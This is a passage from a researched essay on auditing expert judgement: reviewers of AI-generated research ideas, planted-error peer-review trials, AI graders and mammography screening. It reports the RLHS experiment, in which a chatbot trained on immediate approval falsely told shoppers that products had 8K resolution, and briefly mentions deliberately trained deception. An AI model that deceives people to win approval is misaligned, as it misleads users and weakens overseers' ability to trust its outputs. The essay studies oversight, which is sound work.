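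These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas. The 95% interval for the AI ideas runs from −0.25 to 0.54 on effectiveness and from −0.64 to 0.09 on excitement, so reviewers may have had moderate skill or none. All the AI ideas had also been selected from thousands, so reviewers who can't rank them may still be able to spot a hopeless idea.

The early scores were probably too noisy to predict much. Individual reviewers' scores for the expected effectiveness of the 49 human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.76. If the ideas had been equally promising and the scores had differed only because reviewers disagreed, averages of two or three reviews would have had a standard deviation of about 1.1. The actual figure was 1.14, so the averages contained almost no sign that some human ideas were more likely to work than others. The same calculation gives a similar result for the AI ideas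 that Si picked by hand, and somewhat more real variation among those that the program ranked highest.

### What the reviewers had overlooked

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Before the experiments, reviewers rarely discussed how a method would be tested, and many assumed that it would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". A high excitement score given on that condition isn't exactly a mistake, even though the condition was not met. The expected effectiveness score is a fairer test of judgement because reviewers had to make a forecast.

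After the experiments, nearly all reviewers discussed the results. They also found more faults in the design, complaining that one project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, another used different measures from earlier work, and a third needed too much computing.

Some of these faults were unforeseeable, but others were visible in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Another planned a comparison with a technique that doesn't work on models whose inner workings are hidden. Several left out comparisons with obvious competing methods. A reviewer could have found such errors in the first round by checking the plan line by line.

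Reviewers also gave credit for experiments that were unlikely to be run. One AI proposal promised to have native speakers of several languages rate its outputs, and an early reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made this substitution in six of the 24 projects based on AI ideas and in none of those based on human ideas. With those six excluded, scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas.

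### Regression to the mean

A score combines an idea's merit with luck, such as whether it happened to get generous reviewers. Ideas with unusually high scores have, on average, had good luck, and a second panel won't repeat it. Their scores will therefore tend to fall even if nothing about them has changed, while unusually low scores will tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the two panels use the same scale and nothing else changes, then

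expected second score = m + k(x − m),

where x is the first score, m is the average for the kind of idea in question, and k is the share of the variation in first scores that comes from real differences in merit. When k is 1 the score stays where it is, and when k is 0 it falls or rises all the way to the average.

Random assignment does not remove this effect, because a random draw of 24 ideas can still include many whose first scores were high by luck. It did make skilled researchers about equally likely to get either kind of idea. The organisers also didn't choose ideas for their high scores. Choosing them that way would have guaranteed a fall in scores.

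That seems to have happened here. The 24 AI ideas had an average early effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full groups of AI ideas. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If these differences were entirely due to luck, the AI ideas' scores would have fallen by about 0.4 to 0.5 points and the human ideas' scores would have risen by about 0.3, even if the experiments had changed nobody's mind. Together, these shifts would account for 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points. The remaining gap of just over one point is close to the edge of statistical significance, judging from the published p-value.

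The AI ideas' early lead of 1.17 points on expected effectiveness may have been entirely due to chance, since reviewers did not rate the AI ideas significantly higher on this measure in the full groups. That would leave only the final difference of 0.66 points, which could also be due to chance.

The argument is much weaker for the other scores. On excitement, the same adjustment removes at most 0.6 of the 1.84 points. On novelty, it removes at most about 0.1 of the 1.04 points, because the AI ideas' lead was about the same in the sample as in the full groups, where it was significant. Chance therefore doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost their lead in novelty, but novelty is the score that running experiments helps least to judge. Effectiveness is the most factual of the scores, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

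Having a new panel score the 43 original proposals without seeing any results would help to separate luck from misjudgement, because the new scores would not be affected by the first panel's luck. At the original rate of $25 a review, three reviews of each proposal would cost about $3,200.

### Dropouts and a second set of opinions

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if people drop out. Of the 66 researchers who began, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues report that one of them had an idea too vague to carry out and that the others left for various personal reasons. Some of those others may also have stopped because their experiments were failing. If so, the finished projects look better than the full set would have, and if this happened more often with AI ideas, the real drop in those ideas' scores was larger than the measured one.

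Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea, which may have helped the human ideas. But reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same for how closely they followed the original idea.

The later scores are still expert opinion, because reviewers who saw the results had to judge how much an improvement mattered and whether the comparison was fair. These reviewers were also different people from the first panel. If the second panel was harsher overall, both groups of projects would have lost the same number of extra points, and the difference between their drops would stay the same. But if the second panel disliked something more common in AI projects, such as ratings by an AI judge, that would add to the difference.

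Nobody had trained the model on these reviewers' scores. Its ranking step mildly selected for reviewers' taste by favouring ideas that resembled accepted conference papers, because the researchers had picked the ranking method that was best at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. The human writers also had an incentive to please reviewers, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five ideas that scored highest. To the extent that reviewers overrated the AI ideas, they did so without the optimisation pressure that made wrong answers more convincing in the experiments with readers and programmers. A model trained on reviewers' approval could be harder to judge, but the study did not test one.

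### Predicting which of two methods wins

Experts can also forecast results that other researchers already have. This costs far less than new experiments and replaces the second panel's opinion with published measurements. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts two methods from the same published paper, with the results removed, and asked which had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. (Wen also led the study of people grading programs and reading answers.)

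The 25 experts worked on language processing and had written an average of 19 papers each. Five of them judged each of the 45 pairs within their own field, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority chose the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). The 95% Wilson interval is 35% to 63%, so the experts may have been guessing or may have had modest skill.

The experts agreed with one another somewhat more than they would have by guessing, but they were no more accurate than if they had guessed. Individual verdicts matched the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The researchers note that people often favoured mathematically complex methods that did not work, which may be one source of shared mistakes.

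Wen and colleagues also took the best expert in each field, and these five were right on 60.0% of the pairs overall. They call this figure a ceiling because they chose the best experts using the same pairs they scored them on. With about nine pairs per field, the best of five people guessing independently would average around 69%, so the 60.0% is not evidence of skill.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs, seven more pairs than the experts' majority. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs it was right on 77%, which suggests that the 45 pairs were unusually hard, as the researchers say they were. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on results from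 public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time on a similar task, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The descriptions of two methods therefore contain clues to which will do better, although the experts, who had nine minutes and a hard selection of pairs, seem to have made little use of them.

A second test by Wen and colleagues is closer to what an audit of the Stanford reviewers would need. For 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, they recorded whether each beat its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on. Two were ties, and the trained model predicted 21 of the other 33 correctly, with a Wilson interval from 47% to 78%. Si and colleagues have released all their review scores. An auditor could combine those scores with measured results like these to calculate how often early reviewers had backed a method that lost to its baseline, which the published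 averages don't show.

### Ratings before and after customers learned the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a model trained on approval, although the people rating it were not experts. They recruited 200 members of the public online to shop for products with a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products with some features hidden. The chatbot was one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. The researchers had trained one to win approval at the end of the conversation and the other to win approval after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer during both kinds of training.

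Participants decided whether to buy the product and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on approval after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
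| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (1 is best, −1 is worst) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Customers' first ratings were nearly the same for both chatbots, although one led customers to much worse decisions. For the chatbot trained on immediate approval, a customer's first rating did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision. In one example, a model trained this way falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

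The experiment avoids several of the problems in the study of research ideas, because the same people rated the same conversation twice and the researchers knew from the start which products were suitable. However, the chatbot had access to product features that were hidden from the customers, so they could not check its claims. Their first ratings were wrong because they lacked this information, and a television specialist would have lacked it too. Reviewers of research ideas are also missing information, because they don't have the results, but they can at least check whether a dataset exists.

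### Audits that depend on later results

Later results normally exist only for the ideas that someone chose to pursue. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, carries out the 20 that its experts like best, and finds that 12 of them fail. Then 60% of the accepted ideas were bad, but the false acceptance rate, which is the share of all bad ideas that the experts accepted, is unknown. It depends on how many of the 80 rejected ideas would also have failed. The rate is 13% (12 of 92) if all 80 would have failed, and 55% (12 of 22) if only 10 would have. The laboratory can't tell whether its experts are good judges unless it also tries a random sample of the rejected ideas.

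Published results have the same problem, since failed methods seldom become papers. The problem also affects comparisons between versions of one idea. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a blind study of 26 pairs in which a judge saw only the text of each idea. In ten pairs, the judge preferred a rewrite to the version that researchers had carried out. These ten choices aren't necessarily errors, because nobody ran the rewrites and some might have worked better.

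*rTaste* (2026) describes one way to avoid selective follow-up. Six AI models proposed small experiments and ranked them, and a separate AI system then attempted every one, regardless of rank. AI models also judged the results, so the design is more useful than the findings for auditing experts. Si and colleagues came close to this design with people, because an idea's early score did not affect whether it was assigned to a researcher. At their published rates, the pay for finished projects and reviews comes to about $123,000 for 43 results, excluding computing costs. An audit with 80 failed ideas would take more than 8,000 hours of research.

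Results also depend on who runs the experiment, because carrying out an idea "mixes ideation with implementation skill" (*IdeaScientist*, 2026). A programming error or a lucky choice of test data can change the result, however good or bad the idea is. Si and colleagues gave each idea to one researcher, so they couldn't separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the researcher. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well people and AI models design experiments, handles this better by having the same AI programmer carry out everyone's experiments. Each AI model also attempts each task six times, which shows how much the results vary by luck.

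By the time the results arrive, developers may have replaced the model that produced the ideas. The proposals in the Stanford study came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June 2024, and *The Ideation-Execution Gap* appeared at ICLR in 2026. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best current model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Si and colleagues allowed three months for carrying out a single idea.

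Newer models may propose better ideas, which would lower the share of accepted work that is wrong even if reviewers were no better at judging it. They may also write more convincing proposals for ideas that fail, which would raise the false acceptance rate. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proposals can't show which effect is larger.

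## Reviewers tested with planted errors

When work has no test, answer key or later result to check it against, an auditor can create reference labels by planting errors in work known to be sound, such as a published paper. Reviewers read altered and untouched copies without knowing which is which. The auditor then counts how many planted errors they report and how often they object to the untouched copies.

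How well reviewers score depends on whether the auditor counts the errors they find or checks their verdicts. A reviewer who notices one fatal flaw out of nine has missed most of the errors but may still correctly reject the paper.

### Medical papers with deliberate errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Smith (1997) reports in a BMJ editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

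The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they have to sign their reports or when they don't know the authors' names. Neither affected how many weaknesses they found, but reviewers who didn't know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0). Reviewers' verdicts therefore seem to have depended on more than the errors they noticed.

Reviewers might also behave differently when they know they are being tested, a concern that *The present and future of peer review* raises about such trials in general. Godlee and colleagues kept one group unaware of the study, while an otherwise identical group knew about it. They reported one combined average for these two groups, 1.9 weaknesses identified, and found no significant differences between groups. With about 44 reports per group, they could have missed a modest effect.

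In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported a larger trial with 609 BMJ reviewers. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers reporting randomised trials. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

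*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers of the first paper found an average of 2.58 of its nine major errors, or 29%. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 64%. Three real reviewers would find fewer, because some errors were much easier to spot than others, so their findings would overlap more. In all three papers, reviewers most often noticed that the randomisation was biased.

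The reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally able and careful and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to condemn the paper, which may explain some of the extra variation. If so, the 29% understates what the reviewers could have found.

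| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Recommended rejection, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine on the second paper. On the third, the remaining gap was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the first paper and for multiple comparisons. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the medical evidence, is slightly more favourable to training. It reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7, apparently on the third paper, and calls this low-certainty evidence of a slight improvement.

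Reviewers look much better when judged by their rejection rates than by the number of errors they found. Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers should be rejected, and about three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second. The other quarter did not necessarily recommend accepting it, since they could also ask for major revisions.

Every paper in the trial was faulty, so there is no false rejection rate to compare with these rates. Training raised the rejection rate for the second paper from 76% to as much as 92%, which could mean that trained reviewers were more discerning or only harsher. They also found more of the errors, so some of the increase was probably justified. Sending the same reviewers a paper without planted errors would have shown how much.

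### Experts checking an AI judge of teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured both kinds of mistake. EduPanel is an automatic grader that scores a teaching video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, for a particular kind of student. The researchers planted errors in the grader's scores instead of in the videos, so their study directly tests experts checking an automatic grader.

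Twelve people recruited from universities in Taiwan scored 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. All had a degree and teaching experience, but not necessarily expertise in all four subjects. They first scored every video on their own. They then saw the score and reasons that the assistant, EduPanel, gave for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could change their scores. The researchers had deliberately made some of EduPanel's scores wrong by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them about the planted errors.

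The researchers discarded some invalid planted errors and compared the remaining 26 with 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of the reference label. An expert caught a planted error by rating their agreement with it as 1 or 2. The same rating for any of the 80 unaltered scores counted as a false alarm.

| Experts' response | Planted errors (312 ratings) | Sound scores (960 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
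| Disagreed with the AI's score | 44% | 10% |
| Changed their own score | 21% | 17% |
| Changed it in the direction of the AI's error | about 4% | – |
| Changed it by usefully adopting the AI's view | – | 16% |

The experts therefore let 56% of the planted errors pass, though some experts may have been undecided. Their average agreement was 2.73 with the false scores, just below the midpoint of the scale, and 3.85 with the sound ones. The test used only 26 different errors, and counting each one once gives a cautious 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 63% for the share caught.

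Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the ratings experts revised on planted errors (about 11 of 66) moved towards the error. They report this alongside a 16% rate of useful changes on sound scores, but that figure is a share of all 960 ratings, including those the experts left unchanged. Calculated the same way, harmful changes make up about 4% of all ratings on planted errors.

Experts can notice an error without changing their own scores, so a low rate of revision does not mean that they ignored what they noticed. An expert who has given a video 4 and then sees a false 2 from the AI should object to the 2 and keep the 4. An expert who misses the error may also keep the 4, in which case the expert's own score is still unharmed. But if the expert's job were to approve the AI's score, missing the error would let the false 2 stand. The experts also scored each video before seeing the AI's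 score, which probably protected them. People who see the AI's score first may be easier to sway, but the study did not test this.

The same design makes it harder to tell why experts caught an error. They could object simply because the AI's score was far from their own, without finding anything wrong in its reasons. Experts caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, which fits that explanation. The overall catch rate also depends on which errors the auditor chooses. With only two-point errors, the same experts would have caught 29% instead of 44%.

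Another weakness is that the reference labels are not independent of the grader, because one researcher settled them after reading the experts' scores and the AI's commentary. Replacing the labels with various averages of the experts' first scores barely changed how well the experts separated planted errors from sound scores.

### How a recent benchmark builds and scores errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) control the size of the planted errors. Their benchmark tests AI systems that review scientific papers, so its results don't show what human experts miss, but an auditor could use the same design to test human experts.

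The researchers took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four versions of each. One version was clean, and the other three each contained four errors, one of each type: a mistake about a cited source, a numerical mistake, a mathematical mistake and a general mistake, such as a conflict between the methods and the results. Each type came in three sizes. For example, a subtle citation error shifted a quoted value by one standard deviation, a clear one credited a source with the wrong method, and a blatant one reversed the source's conclusion. A language model made each edit, and a program checked that it met the requirements. One paper had too little mathematics for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in all.

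Three AI models then decide by majority whether a review has identified each error. A negative review gets no credit unless it names the planted error, so a system can't score well just by being harsh. Objections to the clean copies need a separate check, because a real paper may have faults of its own. Zubeldia and colleagues check mathematical and numerical objections with programs and the rest with AI models, and classify each objection as a real problem, a false alarm or unclear. The medical trials counted only planted errors, so reviewers got no credit for finding flaws that were already in the papers.

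The researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 61.3% for the best single language model. Two smaller models trained on reviews of machine learning papers caught less than 3% in either field. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10%. Like the experts in the teaching study, nearly all the systems caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. Skepthical retrieves and reads the cited papers, but it caught fewer than half of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 27% of them.

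Human referees could review the same copies if each saw only one version of a paper. The auditor could then measure a catch rate for each type and size of error and weight these rates to match the errors expected in real work. Getting the weights right would be difficult, and Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of planted errors may not match the errors that occur naturally.

### Whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones

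An error rate from planted errors applies to real work only if natural errors are about as hard to find. Planted ones are probably easier, for several reasons. People tend to plant kinds of errors they already know about, and reviewers know about them too. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes putting ten errors into each paper by breaking reporting checklists such as STARD, so a reviewer who knows the checklist knows where to look. A planted change can also clash with the text around it. If an auditor alters a number in the abstract, the results section still has the right one, whereas an author who made a mistake in the analysis will report the same wrong number in both places. Natural errors are also likely to be harder to find because they have survived the author's own checks.

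Planted errors can also lack the surrounding signs that reveal a real mistake. An author who misunderstands a method may describe it vaguely, choose the wrong comparison and misread the result, and each of these can make a reviewer suspicious. When an auditor changes one sentence in a good paper, the rest still looks competent. The mathematicians who refereed AI proofs often found gaps where a solution gave little detail and cited papers loosely, but a false step inserted into a careful human proof would lack those signs.

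The number of errors and the setting also matter. The medical papers contained a far larger number of serious errors than BMJ reviewers usually see. Some reviewers discovered that their paper came from a published article. Schroter and colleagues report that these reviewers either assumed it must be good or realised someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

The teaching study includes one natural error that was harder to catch than the planted ones. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video on their own, though one mentioned not knowing enough to judge it. EduPanel caught the mistake. Dong and colleagues had excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside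 the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus. Experts would probably miss many such errors, so the 44% is probably too high for the full range of mistakes that an automatic grader makes.

The study's data could also support a small comparison of how the same experts responded to planted and natural errors. Six of EduPanel's unaltered scores were more than a point from the reference label, and the researchers left them out of their analysis. But the 12 experts also rated their agreement with those scores, and the researchers have released these ratings. Six scores are too few to measure a catch rate, but they could show a very large difference.

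OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used both kinds of error in computer code. Contractors put bugs into programs. Other contractors then wrote critiques of the programs, as did two AI models, including CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained to do this. The contractors had experience with Python but sometimes lacked knowledge of a program's subject. They typically spent 50 minutes on a task, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either model did.

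The natural bugs in the study came from a set that OpenAI called "Human Detected Bugs". People had already found every bug in that set, so it can't show how often people miss natural bugs. AIwire (2024) reports that people who compared the quality of two criticisms often disagreed, but agreed much more when the bug was an inserted one with a written description. Inserted bugs may be easier to judge, or the description may just have told people what to look for. An automated detector can also do well on artificial cases and fail on natural ones, as Wen and colleagues found with the probe that had worked only on deliberately trained deception.

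Medical reviewers seem to miss natural faults about as often as planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. This is close to the share of planted errors that reviewers found in Godlee and colleagues' study (a quarter) and in the larger BMJ trial (29%). But the reviewers were different, and leaving a detail out of a report is a different fault from running a biased trial, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

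Measuring a catch rate for natural errors also requires someone to decide what counts as an error, and that decision can greatly change the count. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI products that write up medical consultations, using AI models to propose possible errors and then confirm or reject them. When they replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one and kept the model and the evidence the same, the model confirmed 79.0% of the proposed errors instead of 9.3%. If reviewers had found the same number of those errors in both cases, their catch rate would have appeared more than eight times as high under the strict instruction. Planted errors largely avoid this problem because the auditor decides in advance what the errors are.

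Fox and colleagues also wrote scenarios containing details that such products tend to mishandle. Only 18.3% of the resulting notes contained a confirmed error, compared with 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors. These figures measure how often the products make mistakes, not how often people notice them, but they suggest that a test is not necessarily harder than ordinary work just because its designers tried to make it so.

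A fairer comparison could start with papers whose authors later corrected an error, such as the 100 mathematics papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected. The original version of each paper contains the natural error. The corrected version is a known-good control, and a copy of it with a new error of the same type and importance is the planted case. Each specialist would read a mixture of all three, but only one version of any paper. If the true detection rates are 45% for planted errors and 30% for natural ones, an auditor would need about 160 errors of each kind, with one verdict on each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 109 errors in the collection would be too few.

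## Radiologists and fingerprint examiners: do error rates on test cases match those at work?

Breast cancer screening lets researchers score the same radiologists on test cases and on their daily work. A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either recalls the woman for further tests or sends her back to routine screening. Biopsies show which recalled women have cancer, and a year or two of follow-up reveals most of the cancers that the radiologist missed. Fingerprint examiners rarely learn the truth about a real case, so their error rates come mostly from tests.

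Radiologists report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer they call back for more tests, and specificity, the share of healthy women they do not call back. A missed cancer corresponds to a wrong output that a grader accepts, so the false acceptance rate is 100% minus sensitivity and the false rejection rate is 100% minus specificity.

### Five comparisons of tests with practice

Some researchers ask whether the mammogram readers who do best on a test set also do best at work. Rutter, working with Taplin, compared test and work performance at one American health organisation (*Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, 1999). Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues did the same across six American registries (*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, 2017). Chen, James and colleagues used the PERFORMS scheme, in which readers for the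 British screening programme report on a set of difficult cases every year (*Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, 2019).

Other researchers give radiologists scans they have already reported on at work and check whether their readings change. Two examples are *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008) and an Australian study, *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013).

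| Study | Readers | Test cases for each reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutter | 27 | 113, including 30 cancers | Correlation with practice: 0.19 for sensitivity, 0.41 for specificity |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 | About 110, including 15 or 30 cancers | Correlation with practice: 0.15 for sensitivity, 0.14 for specificity |
| Chen and colleagues | 447 | The PERFORMS set | Test scores differed between groups with better and worse records at work |
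| *The "laboratory" effect* | 9 | 276 to 300 | Readers did better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another |
| Soh and colleagues | 10 | 200 of the reader's own past cases | Agreement with the original reports: 0.69 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect |

The British result looks stronger than it is because the study was so large. The published test statistic implies that a reader's group at work accounts for only about 4% of the variation in test scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.2. An earlier PERFORMS study of 39 readers, summarised by Miglioretti and colleagues, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.41 on several measures. Most of these studies find some link between test scores and performance at work, but none finds one strong enough for an employer to identify weak readers with confidence.

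### Chance, and a real change in behaviour

Correlations for sensitivity are low partly because readers see so few cancers at work. Rutter reports that the 27 readers saw an average of 15 each over four years, and one saw only one. The test films did not separate the readers well either. Readers' sensitivities on the test had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 30 cancers per reader, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 7 points among equally skilled readers.

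Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(k₁k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the shares of the variation in the two scores that come from real differences between readers. If both shares are 0.4, a perfect match between skill on the test and skill at work would appear as a correlation of only 0.4.

Chance is a much poorer explanation for the weak correlation in specificity, because radiologists read many mammograms from healthy women. Those in the study by Miglioretti and colleagues had each read at least 199 mammograms from women without cancer at work, and 3,554 on average. Their specificity on the test ranged from 30% to 97%, a much wider spread than chance would produce. Both scores were fairly precise, yet the correlation between them was 0.14. Many radiologists therefore seem to have used a different threshold for recalling a woman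 on the test than at work.

Rutter used a model that separates this threshold from a reader's ability to tell films with cancer from healthy ones. The correlation between test and practice was 0.22 for the threshold and −0.03 for ability. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the second is compatible with values from −0.48 to 0.45. Many of the 27 readers worked together and discussed difficult cases, which may have made them too similar for a correlation to show.

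Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that a test reflects practice better if it contains few cancers and they are hard to see. On the two test sets with 15 mostly difficult cancers, the correlation between sensitivity on the test and at work reached 0.46 when an expert panel decided which women needed a recall. But on a set with 30 equally difficult cancers it was −0.51, so radiologists who did better on that test tended to do worse at work. That figure is based on only 15 radiologists. With groups this small and many combinations to compare, the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance.

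An audit usually needs a group's average error rate, which is easier to estimate than each member's rank. This estimate depends most on the choice of cases. The same radiologists had an average sensitivity of 69% on the tests and 87% at work, but the test cases were harder than ordinary ones. When radiologists originally read those same scans in the clinic, their sensitivity ranged from 73% to 83% across the five sets, compared with 72% to 83% on the test. The comparison is inexact because different radiologists made most of the original readings and the test used digitised copies of film, but it suggests that the 18-point gap came mainly from the harder cases rather than from being tested.

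### The same scans in the clinic and in the laboratory

Gur and colleagues called the difference between clinical and experimental readings the laboratory effect. Their radiologists did better in the clinic, but in the study by Soh and colleagues, median sensitivity was higher in the test, although not significantly. According to Soh and colleagues, readers in two earlier studies had some aids only in the clinic. Gur's readers had software that marked suspicious areas, and Rutter's had ultrasound and extra magnified views. Losing these aids would lower anyone's test results. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except in one test condition where they removed the women's earlier mammograms. Agreement with the original reports was lowest in that condition.

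The way Soh and colleagues chose their cases probably contributed to the rise in sensitivity. For each reader, they looked for ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed, though five readers had not missed that many. Original sensitivity was therefore close to 50% by design. Some of the misses would have been momentary lapses that the reader was unlikely to repeat in any setting. This is regression to the mean, which also lowered the scores of research ideas that had started with lucky reviews.

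The agreement figures in this study are values of Kendall's W, which measures how similarly sets of ratings order the same cases. With two sets of ratings, W is 0.5 when they are unrelated, and an ordinary rank correlation is 2W − 1. The values of 0.72 and 0.73 for readings with earlier mammograms therefore correspond to correlations of about 0.45. Five other readers who read one set of cases twice under identical conditions had a W of 0.77, a correlation of 0.54. So moving from clinic to test changed readers' decisions only slightly more than repeating the same test would have, but even the repeat changed many of them.

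### People miss more targets when targets are rare

Targets are usually far more common in tests than at work, because paying experts to read thousands of healthy scans is expensive. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

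The main explanation is that people adjust to how often targets appear. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before reporting one, and they stop searching sooner. This is usually sensible, since an ambiguous shape is then less likely to be a target. Another proposal is that people who have answered "no" many times in a row press the same key again before they can stop themselves.

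Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to the ordinary screening queue at a large academic hospital, with invented names and matching records. Fifty showed confirmed cancers, and 50 came from women who had remained free of cancer for at least two years. The added scans raised the share with cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience shared the queue, and each added scan went to only one of them.

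The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The system identified a case as inserted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, which also kept the invented patients out of the hospital's records. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the fourteen read all 100 scans in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Ordinary screening, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
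|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during ordinary screening. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The cancers were therefore visible to specialists who expected to find them.

The 95% Wilson interval for the 30% is 19% to 44%. The published significance test seems to treat the six readings of each cancer as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Counting each cancer once would weaken the evidence but probably not remove it.

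A change of threshold may not account for the whole difference. A standard model of detection assumes that each scan gives the reader an impression of some strength, and that the reader recalls every woman whose scan exceeds a threshold. If the readers were as able at work as in the test session and only raised their threshold enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers at work, but they missed 30%. They may also have searched less thoroughly or been interrupted more often. However, the 20% rate comes from only 50 healthy scans, so the underlying rate could have been as low as 11%, and a threshold high enough to produce that rate would explain nearly all the misses.

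The two settings also differed in other ways. Readers in the laboratory knew that their answers would not affect any patient's care. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would have reduced the difference in error rates. The researchers could not vary prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test in which only 1% of scans showed cancer would need thousands of healthy scans.

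Other comparisons found no such effect. Miglioretti and colleagues found that sensitivity for the same scans was similar on the test and at work, even though 14% to 28% of the test cases had cancer, compared with about 0.5% at work. Rutter found no sign that readers were more willing to call a film suspicious on the test. But Miglioretti's test images were of lower quality, and Rutter's readers had fewer aids than at work. Either difference could have hidden an advantage from the higher share of cancers.

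### What an audit with half the items wrong would measure

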